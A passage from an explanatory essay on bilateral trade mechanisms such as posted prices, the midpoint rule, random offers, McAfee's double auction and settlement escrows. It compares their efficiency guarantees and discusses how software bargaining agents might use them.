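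Some posted-price rules are hard to recognise as such. Čopič and Ponsatí describe a mediator who collects both reports and sets the price at their midpoint, but lets the sale go ahead only with a probability that grows with the gap between them. If each dollar of gap adds one percentage point, an $80 buyer who meets a $40 seller has a 40% chance of buying at $60, for an expected gain of $8. If the buyer claimed to value the good at $60, the price would fall to $50, but the chance of a sale would fall to 20% and the expected gain to $6. The buyer gains nothing by understating its value, whatever the seller reports.

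This gives each side the same expected gain, for every pair of values and costs, as a posted price drawn evenly from $0 to $100, even though the reports affect the terms. The mediator needs to know only the range of possible prices, but the gains in the running example are $8.33, half of first-best.

### Letting one side name the price

A mediator can also toss a coin and let the winner make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The responder should accept any price that benefits it, but the proposer has to weigh a better price against the risk of refusal. In the running example, a seller with cost *c* asks for (100 + *c*)/2, and a buyer with value *v* offers *v*/2. In the truthful version, both sides report their reservation prices and the mediator works out the winner's best offer.

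The $45 seller would ask for $72.50 and the $60 buyer would offer $30, so they would not trade, whichever of them made the offer. An $80 buyer and a $50 seller would trade at $75, but only if the seller made the offer. Over all encounters, the random-offer rule completes as many sales as the $50 posted price and yields the same $12.50.

Under all these unsubsidised rules, the average sale creates $50 of value, the least any unsubsidised rule can average with this prior. A rule has this minimum average exactly when the most reluctant buyer and seller gain nothing from it and the seller receives everything the buyer pays. A designer can therefore rank such rules in this example only by counting sales.

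Only outside money can raise the share of encounters that end in a sale to the efficient 50%. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments cost the mediator $16.67 per encounter and add only $2.60 to the gains under the midpoint rule. The traders keep the subsidy, so it isn't wasted, but somebody has to supply it. A partial subsidy adds more per dollar. With $8.10 per encounter, a mediator could allow every sale with a gap of at least $10, which would raise the gains to $16.20.

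| Rule | Encounters ending in a sale | Gains per encounter | Share of first-best | Expected gain of an $80 buyer | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a $16.67 subsidy | 50% | $16.67 | 100% | $32.00 | Whatever the other side does |
| Midpoint rule, truthful version | 28% | $14.06 | 84% | $15.13 | On average, if the other side is honest |
| Posted price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | 75% | $15.00 | Whatever the other side does |
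| Offer by a randomly chosen side, truthful version | 25% | $12.50 | 75% | $12.50 | On average, if the other side is honest |
| Price drawn evenly from $0 to $100 | 17% | $8.33 | 50% | $8.53 | Whatever the other side does |

The $80 buyer would do almost equally well under the midpoint rule and the posted price. The midpoint rule's advantage comes mostly from traders who can never trade at the posted price, such as a $45 buyer who meets a seller with a cost of $5.

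### Guarantees for unfavourable priors

A designer may want a guarantee that holds for any pair of independent priors, not just the convenient case of evenly spread values and costs. Liu and colleagues proved that the second-best rule guarantees half of the first-best gains from trade. Before their proof, theorists knew only that the guaranteed fraction lay between 0.317 and 0.736.

The proof restricts prices to a finite grid and builds a trading rule one buyer value at a time, starting from the lowest. At each value, it raises the chance of a sale for the sellers with the lowest costs until an inequality holds. Every sale to a low-value buyer adds to the rents of all buyers with higher values, so each step makes the later ones harder. Most of the proof shows that every step can still be completed.

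Liu and colleagues also showed that no higher guarantee is possible. In their worst cases, one group of sellers shares the lowest possible cost, one group of buyers shares the highest possible value, and the other traders' costs and values are spread in between. Sales between the two groups bring in a surplus, which the best rule uses to subsidize sales between a trader in one of the groups and a trader outside them. It completes no sales between two traders outside the groups, and those sales account for close to half of the possible gains.

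Liu and colleagues describe later work that raises the guarantee to about 0.725 when both priors are bounded and the buyer's has a monotone hazard rate. This common assumption about buyers means that each further dollar on the price drives away a growing share of those who remain.

The second-best rule can be complicated because it has to fit the exact shape of both priors. The random-offer rule is much simpler and always achieves at least half of what the second-best does. Its proven guarantee against first-best rose from about 0.12 in 2022 to 1/π (about 0.318) in Jo's *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026). Bei, Wu and Zhou then raised it to 1/*e* (about 0.368) in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026), and proved that 1/*e* is exact for a generalised version of the rule in markets where a mediator must match many buyers with many sellers.

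For one buyer and one seller, the exact figure for the random-offerer rule is still unknown, but it is at most about 0.437. Shang and Chen (2026) showed this in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* by constructing priors under which the rule does no better. An earlier bound, 0.482, came from an AI-guided evolutionary search for seller priors on which the rule performs poorly.

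A seller's offer can waste most of the gains from trade. Suppose the seller's cost is $1, and the chance that the buyer's value is at least *u* dollars is 10/*u*, for every *u* from $10 to $100. The seller could ask for $10 and be sure of a sale, for a profit of $9. But one buyer in ten would pay $100, so asking for $100 brings an expected profit of $9.90, more than any lower price would. The seller therefore asks for $100 and loses nine sales out of ten, which makes the expected gain from trade $9.90, compared with $32.03 under efficient trade.

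If the buyer in this case knew the seller's cost and won the coin toss, it would offer $1 and lose nothing. Under Shang and Chen's priors, the buyer's offers also lose trades. Some sellers have very low costs, so many buyers make offers that are too low for the other sellers to accept. The construction repeats this pattern at smaller and smaller scales.

A posted price has no guarantee of this kind. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) explain this simply in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*. Suppose almost all of the possible gains come from ten kinds of encounter, each contributing equally, and no price suits more than one kind. Then even the best posted price captures only about a tenth of the gains. Independent priors can produce this situation with any number of kinds.

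Acceptance rates are enough to restore a guarantee. McAfee proved that a fixed price achieves at least a share of the first-best gains equal to the smaller of the two sides' acceptance rates. If 60% of buyers and 55% of sellers would accept the price, the guarantee is 55%. This holds because the gain from a worthwhile sale is never more than the buyer's gain at the posted price plus the seller's, counting any loss as zero. The buyer receives its part whenever the seller accepts, and the seller receives its part whenever the buyer accepts.

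If the median buyer's value is above the median seller's cost, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the first-best gains from trade. A platform can observe acceptance rates without asking anyone for a reservation price. McAfee also suggests that proportional losses tend to be largest when sellers' costs are high relative to buyers' values, which makes the total gains small.

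### Why the figures for total welfare look kinder

Many papers report a more reassuring figure for posted prices. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best posted price always achieves at least 73.8% of the greatest possible total welfare, and Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found the same number. Total welfare is the value of the good to whoever ends up with it, so it includes what the good was worth to the seller before any trade.

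In the running example, the good is worth $50 on average to the seller, so average total welfare is $50 if nobody trades. Efficient trade raises it to $66.67, and a posted price of $50 raises it to $62.50, which is 94% of the maximum. A guarantee of 73.8% of the maximum is weak in this case because welfare without any trade is already 75%.

Lin and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible gains from trade that the best posted price guarantees. The share is 54% when the possible gains equal the seller's average value for the good, 36% when they are a tenth of that value, and 26% when they are a hundredth. The guarantee is therefore weakest when trade can add the least. The welfare figure doesn't show this because it includes the seller's original value, which makes up most of the total when the gains are small.

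The worst case for total welfare occurs when the possible gains are about 2.6 times the seller's original value. In this case, the buyer's value is almost always ordinary but very occasionally enormous, and the seller's costs are spread over much the same range as the ordinary values. A price low enough for an ordinary buyer is too low for many sellers, while a price high enough for every seller is acceptable only to the rare buyer with an enormous value.

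Other rules can do slightly better on this measure. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) let the buyer make the offer subject to a reserve price, and proved that a well-chosen reserve secures 74.6% of maximum welfare. This rule only requires honesty to be the buyer's best strategy on average. Babaioff and colleagues report that the second-best rule guarantees about 88.8%. A designer comparing rules for bargaining agents should usually measure the gains from trade instead, since bargaining can affect only that part of total welfare.

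### What destroying money can add

A designer who wants dominant strategies has one way around Hagerty and Rogerson's result, which is to have the mediator charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and destroy the difference. For most kinds of rule, destroying money doesn't help. If honesty only has to be best on average, the mediator can always return the money through different payments and leave the traders at least as well off. Destroying money also cannot help a dominant-strategy rule without randomness, but Babaioff and colleagues showed in November 2026 that it can help a randomized one.

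Their argument starts from two possible sales that can't both happen at the same price. In one, the seller's cost is $0 and the buyer's value is $49. In the other, the seller's cost is $51 and the buyer's value is $100. A mediator who drew a price at random could complete each sale half the time, but could raise the chance of one only by lowering the chance of the other.

If the mediator completed both for certain, it would also have to complete a sale between the $0 seller and the $100 buyer. This buyer could claim to value the good at $49, so the mediator could charge it at most $49. The seller could claim a cost of $51, so the mediator would have to pay it at least $51 and would be at least $2 short.

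The first two sales could instead go ahead 98% of the time, and the third always. The $100 buyer then pays at a rate of $49 for the 98% chance of a sale it could have had by lying, and at its full value of $100 for the extra 2%, for a total of $50.02. The seller receives payment at a rate of $51 for the 98% and nothing for the extra 2%, for a total of $49.98. This leaves the mediator with 4 cents to spare.

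The traders lose out in the first two encounters, where the mediator has to burn the whole gain to keep everyone honest. They benefit in encounters like the third, where they keep more than half of the gain. By chaining many such steps, Babaioff and colleagues found independent priors under which the buyer and the seller each do better than under any posted price, by as large a factor as one likes. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, had already beaten posted prices with a related rule, but only for correlated values and costs.

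Even with money burning, no dominant-strategy rule can guarantee a fixed share of first-best for all priors. The idea also looks awkward in practice, because the designer has to tune many probabilities to one another and a mediator who collects money to destroy it has an incentive to keep some.

### Which rule suits which market

The midpoint rule has the largest gains of any unsubsidised rule in the table, and two agents could run it by exchanging sealed offers, without confiding in a mediator. But the $14.06 depends on both agents using the straight-line equilibrium, and the game has many other equilibria. If it became customary to trade at $10, buyers with values above $10 would offer $10, sellers with costs below $10 would ask for $10, and everyone else would make offers that never led to a trade. No one could gain by breaking with the custom alone. The gains would be only $4.50 per encounter,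 or 50 cents if the customary price were $1.

Leininger, Linhart and Radner, in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1987), found families of equilibria like these, ranging from second-best to worthless. They concluded that equilibrium theory gives no basis for recommending sealed offers in practice. The published version, *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), adds that the rule might still be defensible if bargainers turn out to use straight-line strategies.

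People may roughly follow the straight-line equilibrium. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight laboratory experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved broadly as that equilibrium predicts. Software agents might not do the same, since they could settle on a custom that no human bargainer would.

The truthful version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Agents could still coordinate on useless reports, but the mediator can advise both sides to report honestly, and following that advice is in each side's interest as long as the other does too. With sealed offers, the mediator has no such obvious advice to give.

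The truthful version, however, depends on the mediator having the right prior. If it uses the $25 rule when sellers' costs never exceed $50, a buyer with a value of $100 could report $75 without losing any sales and would save $8.33 on each one. An agent that knew the market better than the mediator would soon discover this. With a posted price, a mistaken prior makes the price less suitable but never gives anyone a reason to lie, and it does no harm if one side's answer leaks to the other.

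The random-offer rule suits a market that the traders understand better than the platform does. If the agents name their own prices, the platform needs no prior and only has to toss the coin and make any refusal final. The agent making the offer will shade it, but doesn't need to claim that it is its true limit. However, skill matters again, because an agent that forecasts the other side's reservation price more accurately will make more profitable offers.

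In the running example, a designer who chooses a posted price over the truthful midpoint rule gives up $1.56 per encounter, or about 11% of the second-best gains. That loss seems reasonable for a rule that gives agents no reason to lie even when the prior is wrong and needs only a yes or a no from each of them. The midpoint rule is more attractive to a mediator who handles many similar deals, can estimate the priors from them, and has convinced both sides that it will refuse a trade between a $60 buyer and a $45 seller every time.

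## Changing the terms of dealing so that the limit loosens

The rules compared so far apply when one buyer and one seller bargain over one good, each side already knows what the good is worth to it, and neither can prove it. A designer who can change one of these conditions may get efficient or nearly efficient trade without a subsidy. Each change requires something different of the traders, and software can meet some of these requirements more easily than people can.

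### Joining before knowing one's price

The theorem assumes that each side decides whether to take part after learning its own reservation price. If both sides commit before then, trade can be truthful, efficient and unsubsidised. Kenneth Arrow described a procedure for this in 1979, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet described it the same year in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism. An externality is the effect of one person's choice on someone else.

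Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, the buyer pays the cost the seller reports. Here it pays the average cost that its own report imposes on sellers, which the mediator calculates from the prior. In the running example, a buyer that reports *v* buys from every seller with a cost below *v*, and those costs average *v*²/200 over all encounters. If the buyer raises its report from $79 to $80, it buys in another 1% of encounters, from sellers with costs of about $79.50, and its payment rises by 79.5 cents. Raising the report is worthwhile for a buyer with a value of $80, but not for one with a value of $79.

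Nothing in this charge depends on the seller's report. The mediator can therefore hand the money to the seller without giving it a reason to lie, and can make a similar payment based on the seller's report alone. After a fixed adjustment that leaves the two sides equally well off on average, the buyer pays the seller

$25 + (*v*² − *c*²)/200,

whether or not the good changes hands.

Either side can lose in an individual encounter. A buyer who values the good at $80 pays $49 to a seller who values it at $40, but only $39 to a seller who values it at $60, which leaves the second seller $21 worse off than if it had kept the good. A buyer who values the good at $20 and meets the $60 seller pays $9 and gets nothing.

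Before learning its value or cost, each side expects to gain $8.33 per encounter. But a buyer that then finds the good is worth nothing to it expects to lose $8.33. Buyers with values below about $41 and sellers with costs above about $59 would want to leave, just as they would refuse an $8.33 entry fee under VCG, so the mechanism works only if membership is binding.

A platform could make it binding by collecting that fee before the traders learn their numbers, and then using VCG payments. But the platform would break even only on average, and two colluding traders could drain its funds. If the buyer reports $100 and the seller reports $0, the buyer pays nothing and the platform pays the seller $100. The expected-externality mechanism avoids this risk because all the money passes between the traders.

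A firm could meet the requirement for early commitment by enrolling its purchasing agent for a year, before it knows what it will need. But someone who sends an agent to bargain for one particular flat already knows roughly what it is worth to them, and would join only if they valued it highly. The mechanism also depends on secrecy and a correct prior. If a buyer with a value of $80 learned that the seller had reported $40, it would claim a value just above $40 and pay about $25 instead of $49. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved their main result for independent beliefs, an assumption they concede is very restrictive because it implies that everyone knows what everyone else believes.

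### More buyers and more sellers

A buyer shades its report because the report may set the price. With several traders on each side, a mediator can take the price from somebody who isn't trading. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, turned this into a procedure for a market where each seller has one identical item and each buyer wants one:

1. Rank the buyers from the highest report down and the sellers from the lowest report up, and pair them off in that order.
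2. Find the last pair in which the buyer's report is at least the seller's.
3. Take the midpoint of the two reports in the next pair down, which should not trade. If this price suits both members of the last worthwhile pair, every worthwhile pair trades at it.
4. Otherwise, drop the last worthwhile pair. Each remaining buyer pays what the dropped buyer reported, each remaining seller receives what the dropped seller reported, and the mediator keeps the difference.

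Suppose the buyers' values are $90, $70 and $10, and the sellers' costs are $20, $60 and $95. Two trades are worthwhile. The mediator first considers the midpoint of the third pair, $52.50, as the price. The $60 seller would refuse it, so the mediator drops that seller's trade with the $70 buyer. The $90 buyer pays $70, the $20 seller receives $60, and the mediator keeps $10. The dropped trade would have produced $10 of the possible $80 in gains. If the third buyer's value had been $40 and the third seller's cost $90, the price would have been $65 and both trades would have gone ahead.

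Dropping the trade removes the incentive to lie. If the $70 buyer could trade at a price based on its own report, it would report $61. Instead, it can get the good only by outbidding the $90 buyer, and would then pay $90. The $90 buyer cannot lower its price either, because if it reported $65, the mediator would drop it instead. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for every trader, and the mediator needs no prior.

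*The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) gives the guarantee in its simplest form. If *q* trades are worthwhile, dropping the least valuable one leaves at least 1 − 1/*q* of the possible gains, which is half with two trades and 90% with ten. With one trade the guarantee is zero, so the procedure does not help a lone buyer and seller.

The loss is usually far smaller than this bound. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers drawn as in the running example, about 50 trades are worthwhile. Together they create about $2,500, and the least valuable is typically worth a dollar or two. Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite studied the best possible rule for such markets. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) reports that this rule achieves 84% of first-best with one trader on each side and 99.31% with six.

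A large market may work well even without clever traders. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs bid at random in a double auction, barred only from trading at a loss. The programs captured almost as much of the possible gains as human traders did. Aldridge also notes that the new protocols for commerce between AI agents cover tools, payment and identity, but do not determine who gets a scarce good. A marketplace operator who wanted to use McAfee's rule would have to add it.

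Such a marketplace needs interchangeable goods. Computing time and freight capacity are nearly interchangeable, but an old bicycle or a particular job is not. Agents can find more buyers for the bicycle by searching widely, but it still has only one seller.

McAfee's rule can also leave the mediator with nearly all the gains from trade. In *SBBA*, Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) describe markets with as many buyers as sellers, where all the buyers value the good at about the same high amount and all the sellers have costs close to zero. The rule completes all but one of the trades, but the buyers may pay nearly their full value while the sellers receive almost nothing. They propose a variant that leaves the mediator with neither a profit nor a loss.

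Another danger is fake traders, which software can create easily. In the example above, the $20 seller could register a second account as a buyer that offers $40. The fake buyer never trades, but its offer raises the suggested price from $52.50 to $67.50. Both worthwhile trades then go ahead, and the seller receives $67.50 instead of $60. McAfee's rule makes honesty the best strategy only for a trader with one identity, so a marketplace for agents would have to check who controls each account.

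### A quota on each answer

Two firms whose agents settle many deals at once can limit how often each agent reports a particular value. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* that the efficiency lost in keeping people honest becomes negligible when enough independent copies of a problem are linked this way. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a single good, whereas linking involves many goods and a single decision about whether to take part in all the deals.

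In a longer version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein explain the method using Myerson's two-number case, with every number divided by ten. Each trader is equally likely to be eager or reluctant. An item costs an eager seller $0 and a reluctant one $8, and it is worth $10 to an eager buyer and $2 to a reluctant one. The rule sets the price halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so two eager traders deal at $5, an eager seller sells to a reluctant buyer at $1, and a reluctant seller sells to an eager buyer at $9. With a single item, an eager seller would gain $1.50 on average by posing as reluctant.

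Now suppose there are *K* items, and each side must call itself eager on exactly half of them. A seller that falsely claims a cost of $8 on one item must falsely claim a cost of $0 on another. The first lie still earns it $1.50, but the second costs it $5.50, because it must accept $5 or $1 for an item that cost it $8. The quota fixes how many times the seller gives each answer, and therefore the money it can expect to collect, so lying can only move its sales from items that cost it $0 to items that cost it $8.

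With evenly spread values, as in the running example, the same idea would require a buyer of 100 items to report one value near each dollar amount from $0 to $100. The buyer would in effect only rank the items, and the mediator would supply the numbers, so the buyer could no longer claim that every item was worth little.

Sometimes the quota itself forces a lie. A seller that happens to be eager on 53 of 100 items must call three of them reluctant. In the two-number case, each percentage point of false labels reduces the average gain per item by 4 cents, from a maximum of $3.50. If both sides choose their forced lies at random and nobody drops out, the results are as follows:

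| Items linked | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% |
| Best rule for one item at a time | 95.2% |

The simplest quota needs more than 90 items before it beats the best rule for single items, but better designs need fewer. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest letting the mediator choose which labels are false, so that one side's forced lies do the least harm given the other's reports. *A note on linked bargaining* introduces a somewhat richer set of reports for buyers and sellers. With these reports, the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of items grows, and the unwanted trades that false labels cause disappear in the limit. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, had to loosen the original bound on how many lies agents tell, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number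 of problems grows.

The quota also rules out the worthless equilibria that can arise with sealed offers. A seller that reports as truthfully as its quota allows gets close to its target gain whatever the buyer does, because the buyer has a quota too. No equilibrium can give the seller much less than that, so all equilibria approach the same efficient result.

Participation also becomes easier. Each side can look at all its valuations before deciding whether to join, and if either refuses, nothing trades. Someone with a single need may find that it is worth very little, but a firm with a thousand needs will rarely find that their average value is far from what it expected, so seeing the valuations first makes little difference to its decision.

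Purchasing agents that handle thousands of small orders could meet these conditions, and anyone can check a quota by counting. But the quota must match the true frequencies. A buyer that is eager for 70% of the items would have to lie about a fifth of them. The items' values must also be independent, and a cash shortage that makes a buyer reluctant about everything at once would violate this.

### Dealing again tomorrow

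Repeated dealing can also hold members to a bargain. Suppose a buyer and a seller meet repeatedly, draw a new value and cost each time, and use the expected-externality payments. A buyer with a value of $0 today expects to lose $8.33 in this encounter but to gain $8.33 in each later one. If leaving means never trading with this seller again, the buyer will stay as long as the expected number of later encounters, discounted for delay, is at least one.

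The threat is weaker if the two agents would go back to haggling. In the equilibrium of the midpoint rule, each side gains $7.03 per encounter, so membership adds only $1.30. The buyer would then need to expect more than six further encounters to accept today's loss.

Both calculations assume that the two sides enrol before they learn anything. Garrett (2022) studied repeated trade in which values and costs change at random and traders become available at random times. Under a condition similar to the original theorem's overlapping ranges, efficient trade again requires an expected subsidy. Separate mechanisms for each period can achieve the smallest possible subsidy, so a contract that spans periods cannot reduce it further. A platform that lets agents register whenever they like should therefore not count on repetition to remove the limit.

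Reputation without a designed rule gives an even weaker guarantee of efficiency. Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that repeated games with private information often cannot sustain even approximately efficient behaviour, and that the standard theorems about such games allow many inefficient equilibria.

### Owning the good together

The theorem assumes that the seller starts with the whole good. Cramton and colleagues asked what happens when each side owns a share and both want the whole good to go to whoever values it more. They had in mind business partners who split up, heirs to a farm and a divorcing couple with a house.

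"Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently" proposes a sealed-bid game for two equal partners whose values for the good are evenly spread from $0 to $100. The higher bidder takes the good and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value *v* bids *v*²/200. A partner with a value of $80 bids $32, one with a value of $60 bids $18, and the first buys out the second for $14. This is the expected-externality payment again, without the fixed $25. The $60 partner loses $16 in this case, because its half was worth $30 to it, but its average gain across all the partners it might have met is $4.67.

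Every other partner expects to gain too. The one with the least to gain has a value of $50. It is as likely to buy as to sell, so it has no reason to overstate or understate its value and needs no extra payment to report it truthfully. In an ordinary sale, the seller knows it wants a higher price and the buyer knows it wants a lower one. Even the partner with a value of $50 expects to be $4.17 better off than if it kept its half.

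Efficient dissolution can remain possible when the shares are unequal. If values are evenly spread, the squares of the two shares must add up to no more than two thirds, so one partner can own up to 79%. The larger owner receives a fixed payment before the bidding, $10 for a partner with 70%. At 100%, the condition fails and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

Many partnerships use a cruder clause, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Cramton and colleagues note that this is inefficient, because the partner that names the price generally won't name its true value.

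Shared ownership would suit agents bargaining for firms that have paid jointly for a dataset or a machine, and it may be worth arranging in advance. Cramton and colleagues suggested something similar for airport landing slots, which the American aviation regulator had proposed to allocate by lottery. Each airline would instead own a share of a slot equal to its chance of winning the lottery, and the airlines would then bid for the slot. Shared ownership doesn't help a shop that already owns all of what it wants to sell.

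Ownership also matters when two different goods are for sale at once. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that efficient trade is possible for some priors if each side owns one of two complements, which are goods worth more together than separately. Suppose two firms each own a patent worth at most $50 to them alone, but the pair is worth more than $100 to one of them. The pair is then worth more than the two firms could together claim to be giving up. If one firm owns both complements, efficient trade is impossible under every prior.

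For substitutes, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, the pattern reverses. Efficient trade is impossible if each side owns one, but may be possible if one side owns both. The second result requires that owning an extra asset can be a burden, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, so it doesn't hold when owners can discard an unwanted asset for free.

### Bets on the other side's number

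In many markets the buyer's value and the seller's cost move together. When freight is scarce, shippers value a lorry more and hauliers face higher costs. The mediator can then infer something about the seller's likely cost from the buyer's value, and can use this link to punish lies. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed the method for auctions in the 1980s, and McAfee and Philip Reny later applied it to other problems, including trade between one buyer and one seller.

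In the case with costs of $0 or $8 and values of $10 or $2, suppose that a $10 buyer now meets an $8 seller 60% of the time and a $2 buyer meets a $0 seller 60% of the time. If the mediator splits the difference, a $10 buyer gains $1 more on average by claiming $2 than by telling the truth. The mediator can attach a bet to that claim, so that a buyer who reports $2 wins $2 if the seller reports $0 and loses $3 if the seller reports $8.

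An honest $2 buyer breaks even on this bet on average, because it wins $2 60% of the time and loses $3 40% of the time. A $10 buyer that poses as a $2 buyer wins only 40% of the time and loses $1 on average, which cancels its gain from lying. Slightly higher stakes would make honesty strictly better than lying. With a matching bet for sellers, every worthwhile sale goes ahead, nobody expects to lose by joining, and the mediator breaks even on average.

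The stakes grow as the link between the numbers weakens. If the 60% falls to 51%, the buyer must risk losing $36.98 for a chance to win $35.53, on a good that is never worth more than $10. At 50.1%, the stakes are over $370. In principle, any dependence, however weak, removes the limit, but only for traders who can bear such losses and do not mind the risk.

The mediator must also know the odds almost exactly. If the true figure is 50% and the mediator believes it is 51%, an honest $2 buyer loses about 73 cents on the bet, more than the 50 cents it expects to gain from trade, so it declines to take part. An agent that researches the other side before it reports can exploit the bet. Modest bets might be sensible where a strong common factor drives both numbers, but the extreme ones look more like a flaw in the model's assumptions than a usable design.

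### Proof instead of reports

Everything so far assumes that nobody can check whether a trader reports its number truthfully. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) drop this assumption in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Their agents can prove their private information to one another and can commit in advance to actions that depend on each other's commitments.

Proof alone is not enough, because a buyer that proved its value of $80 would invite the seller to ask for $79. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country keeps them out and the war happens.

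Conditional commitment removes this danger. In the running example, the buyer's agent could adopt the policy "I will prove my value if you are bound to prove your cost and to trade at the midpoint whenever my value is higher. Otherwise I will prove nothing and will not trade." If the seller's agent adopts the matching policy, both agents prove their numbers and every worthwhile sale takes place. If the seller's agent adopts any other policy, it doesn't learn the buyer's value and makes no sale.

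DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such policies can support any achievable division of the gains, as long as each side, knowing its own number, expects at least what it would get if the other side tried to punish it. No one can submit a false number, so the division does not have to be incentive compatible and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit does not apply.

The agents must refuse to trade if disclosure fails. If they would haggle under the midpoint rule instead, buyers with values above about $85 would prefer to haggle, because they do better when both sides shade. The agents must therefore be able to bind themselves to walk away from a profitable deal, as a mediator must.

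Two such policies could also wait for each other forever, since each depends on what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program runs the other agent's program to see how it would respond, but with a small probability it cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes both programs skip the check together, so the chain of simulations ends. A cheat can exploit this unchecked cooperation, but only slightly. If the program cooperates unchecked 1% of the time and no one can gain more than $100, a cheat can expect to gain at most about $2.

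Each agent also has to show that the code it reveals is the code that will act, without revealing its private number too early. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect one another inside a secure box that would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything. Sealed hardware might provide such a box. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that the theory requires. Agents from different developers may also be unable to read each other's commitments, a problem that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also raises.

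Even a perfect verification system would need evidence of a reservation price, and only some reservation prices are documented. A dealer that has already agreed to resell a machine for $80 can show the contract, and a manufacturer can show what its parts cost. A seller with a firm offer of $70 from somebody else can prove that it would be foolish to accept less. A bank balance is weaker evidence, because it shows what a buyer could pay, not what it would pay. The reservation price for a flat, a bicycle or a job usually depends on somebody's preferences, which no document records.

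An AI agent's instructions are the one document it has that looks like proof. It could use them to show that its principal had authorised it to pay up to $80 and no more. But a principal who knows that the agent will disclose this figure has an incentive to write down a lower one. If the agents trade at the midpoint of their authorised limits, the principals are in the same position as if they were bargaining under the midpoint rule themselves, and the buyer whose true value is $80 will authorise only $53.33 when facing an honest seller.

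## Giving both reservation prices to a trusted mediator

Few traders can prove their reservation prices, but any two can report them confidentially to a mediator. They first agree on a rule, such as the truthful version of the midpoint rule, which allows a sale only if the buyer's report exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Each agent then sends its report to the mediator, who announces either a sale and its price or "no deal" and never reveals the reports.

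Direct talks reveal much more than mediation does. Suppose both sides follow their equilibrium strategies under the midpoint rule, and a buyer openly offers $61.67. The seller can work out that the buyer's value is $80. If its own cost is $60, it can refuse the offer and hold out for $79. With a mediator, the same seller hears "no deal" and learns only that the buyer's value is below $85. A successful attempt reveals more, since an $80 buyer that pays $56.67 can calculate that the seller's cost was $40. But the buyer already has the good by then, so it can use this knowledge only if the two deal again.

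A mediator also makes a refusal easier to sustain. Two agents that exchange sealed offers directly sometimes discover that they are about to walk away from a sale that would benefit both. A mediator hides this from them, but they may still suspect it. After hearing "no deal", the $80 buyer knows that the seller's cost is above $55, which leaves a 56% chance that it is below $80 and a sale would still benefit both. If the agents can go back to haggling, they lose less from a refusal, so they have more reason to shade their reports. The mediator can decline to run the rule twice, but someone also has to keep the agents from dealing directly, which a marketplace that carries all their messages could do.

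### Settlement escrows

Lawyers and economists first worked out the value of this secrecy in lawsuits. In *Settlement Escrows*, Gertner and Miller (1995) proposed that a plaintiff and a defendant each send a cash figure to a neutral agent, such as the clerk of the court. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the court imposes a settlement at the midpoint between the two figures. Otherwise the agent reports only that there is no settlement, and neither side learns whether the other made an offer.

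The model in their 1994 working paper shows why this could help. Suppose the plaintiff knows the damages, while the defendant knows only that they are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000. The defendant is certain to lose at trial. Preparing the case costs each side $5,000, and a trial costs each another $10,000.

If plaintiffs with damages of up to $20,000 openly demanded $25,000 at the start, the defendant would learn that their cases were weak. The defendant could refuse, spend $5,000 on preparation and then offer $10,000, which all of these plaintiffs would prefer to a trial. It would pay $15,000 in total instead of $25,000. Plaintiffs with weak cases therefore make no early demand, and no case settles before the preparation begins.

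With an escrow, these plaintiffs and the defendant can all submit $25,000. If the defendant withholds its offer, hoping to exploit a weak plaintiff later, it learns only that there was no settlement, whoever it is facing. It expects to pay $63,000 in total either way, so it gains nothing by withholding the offer. A fifth of cases now settle immediately, and each side's expected legal costs fall from $13,000 to $10,000.

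The escrow can also fail completely if each side expects the other to submit nothing, because neither then has a reason to make an offer. In a laboratory test reported in a 2004 paper, also titled *Settlement escrows*, adding an escrow significantly raised settlement rates when the two sides had different information.

Secrecy probably matters less when agents trade ordinary goods. A defendant who learns that a plaintiff would settle cheaply can infer how the trial is likely to go, which lowers the most that the defendant would pay. A buyer who learns that a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle can bargain harder, but the bicycle is still worth the same to the buyer. Gertner and Miller therefore expected exposure to do less damage in sales of ordinary goods. They also noted that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to lawsuits of this kind, because it assumes that neither side's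 information affects the other's reservation price.

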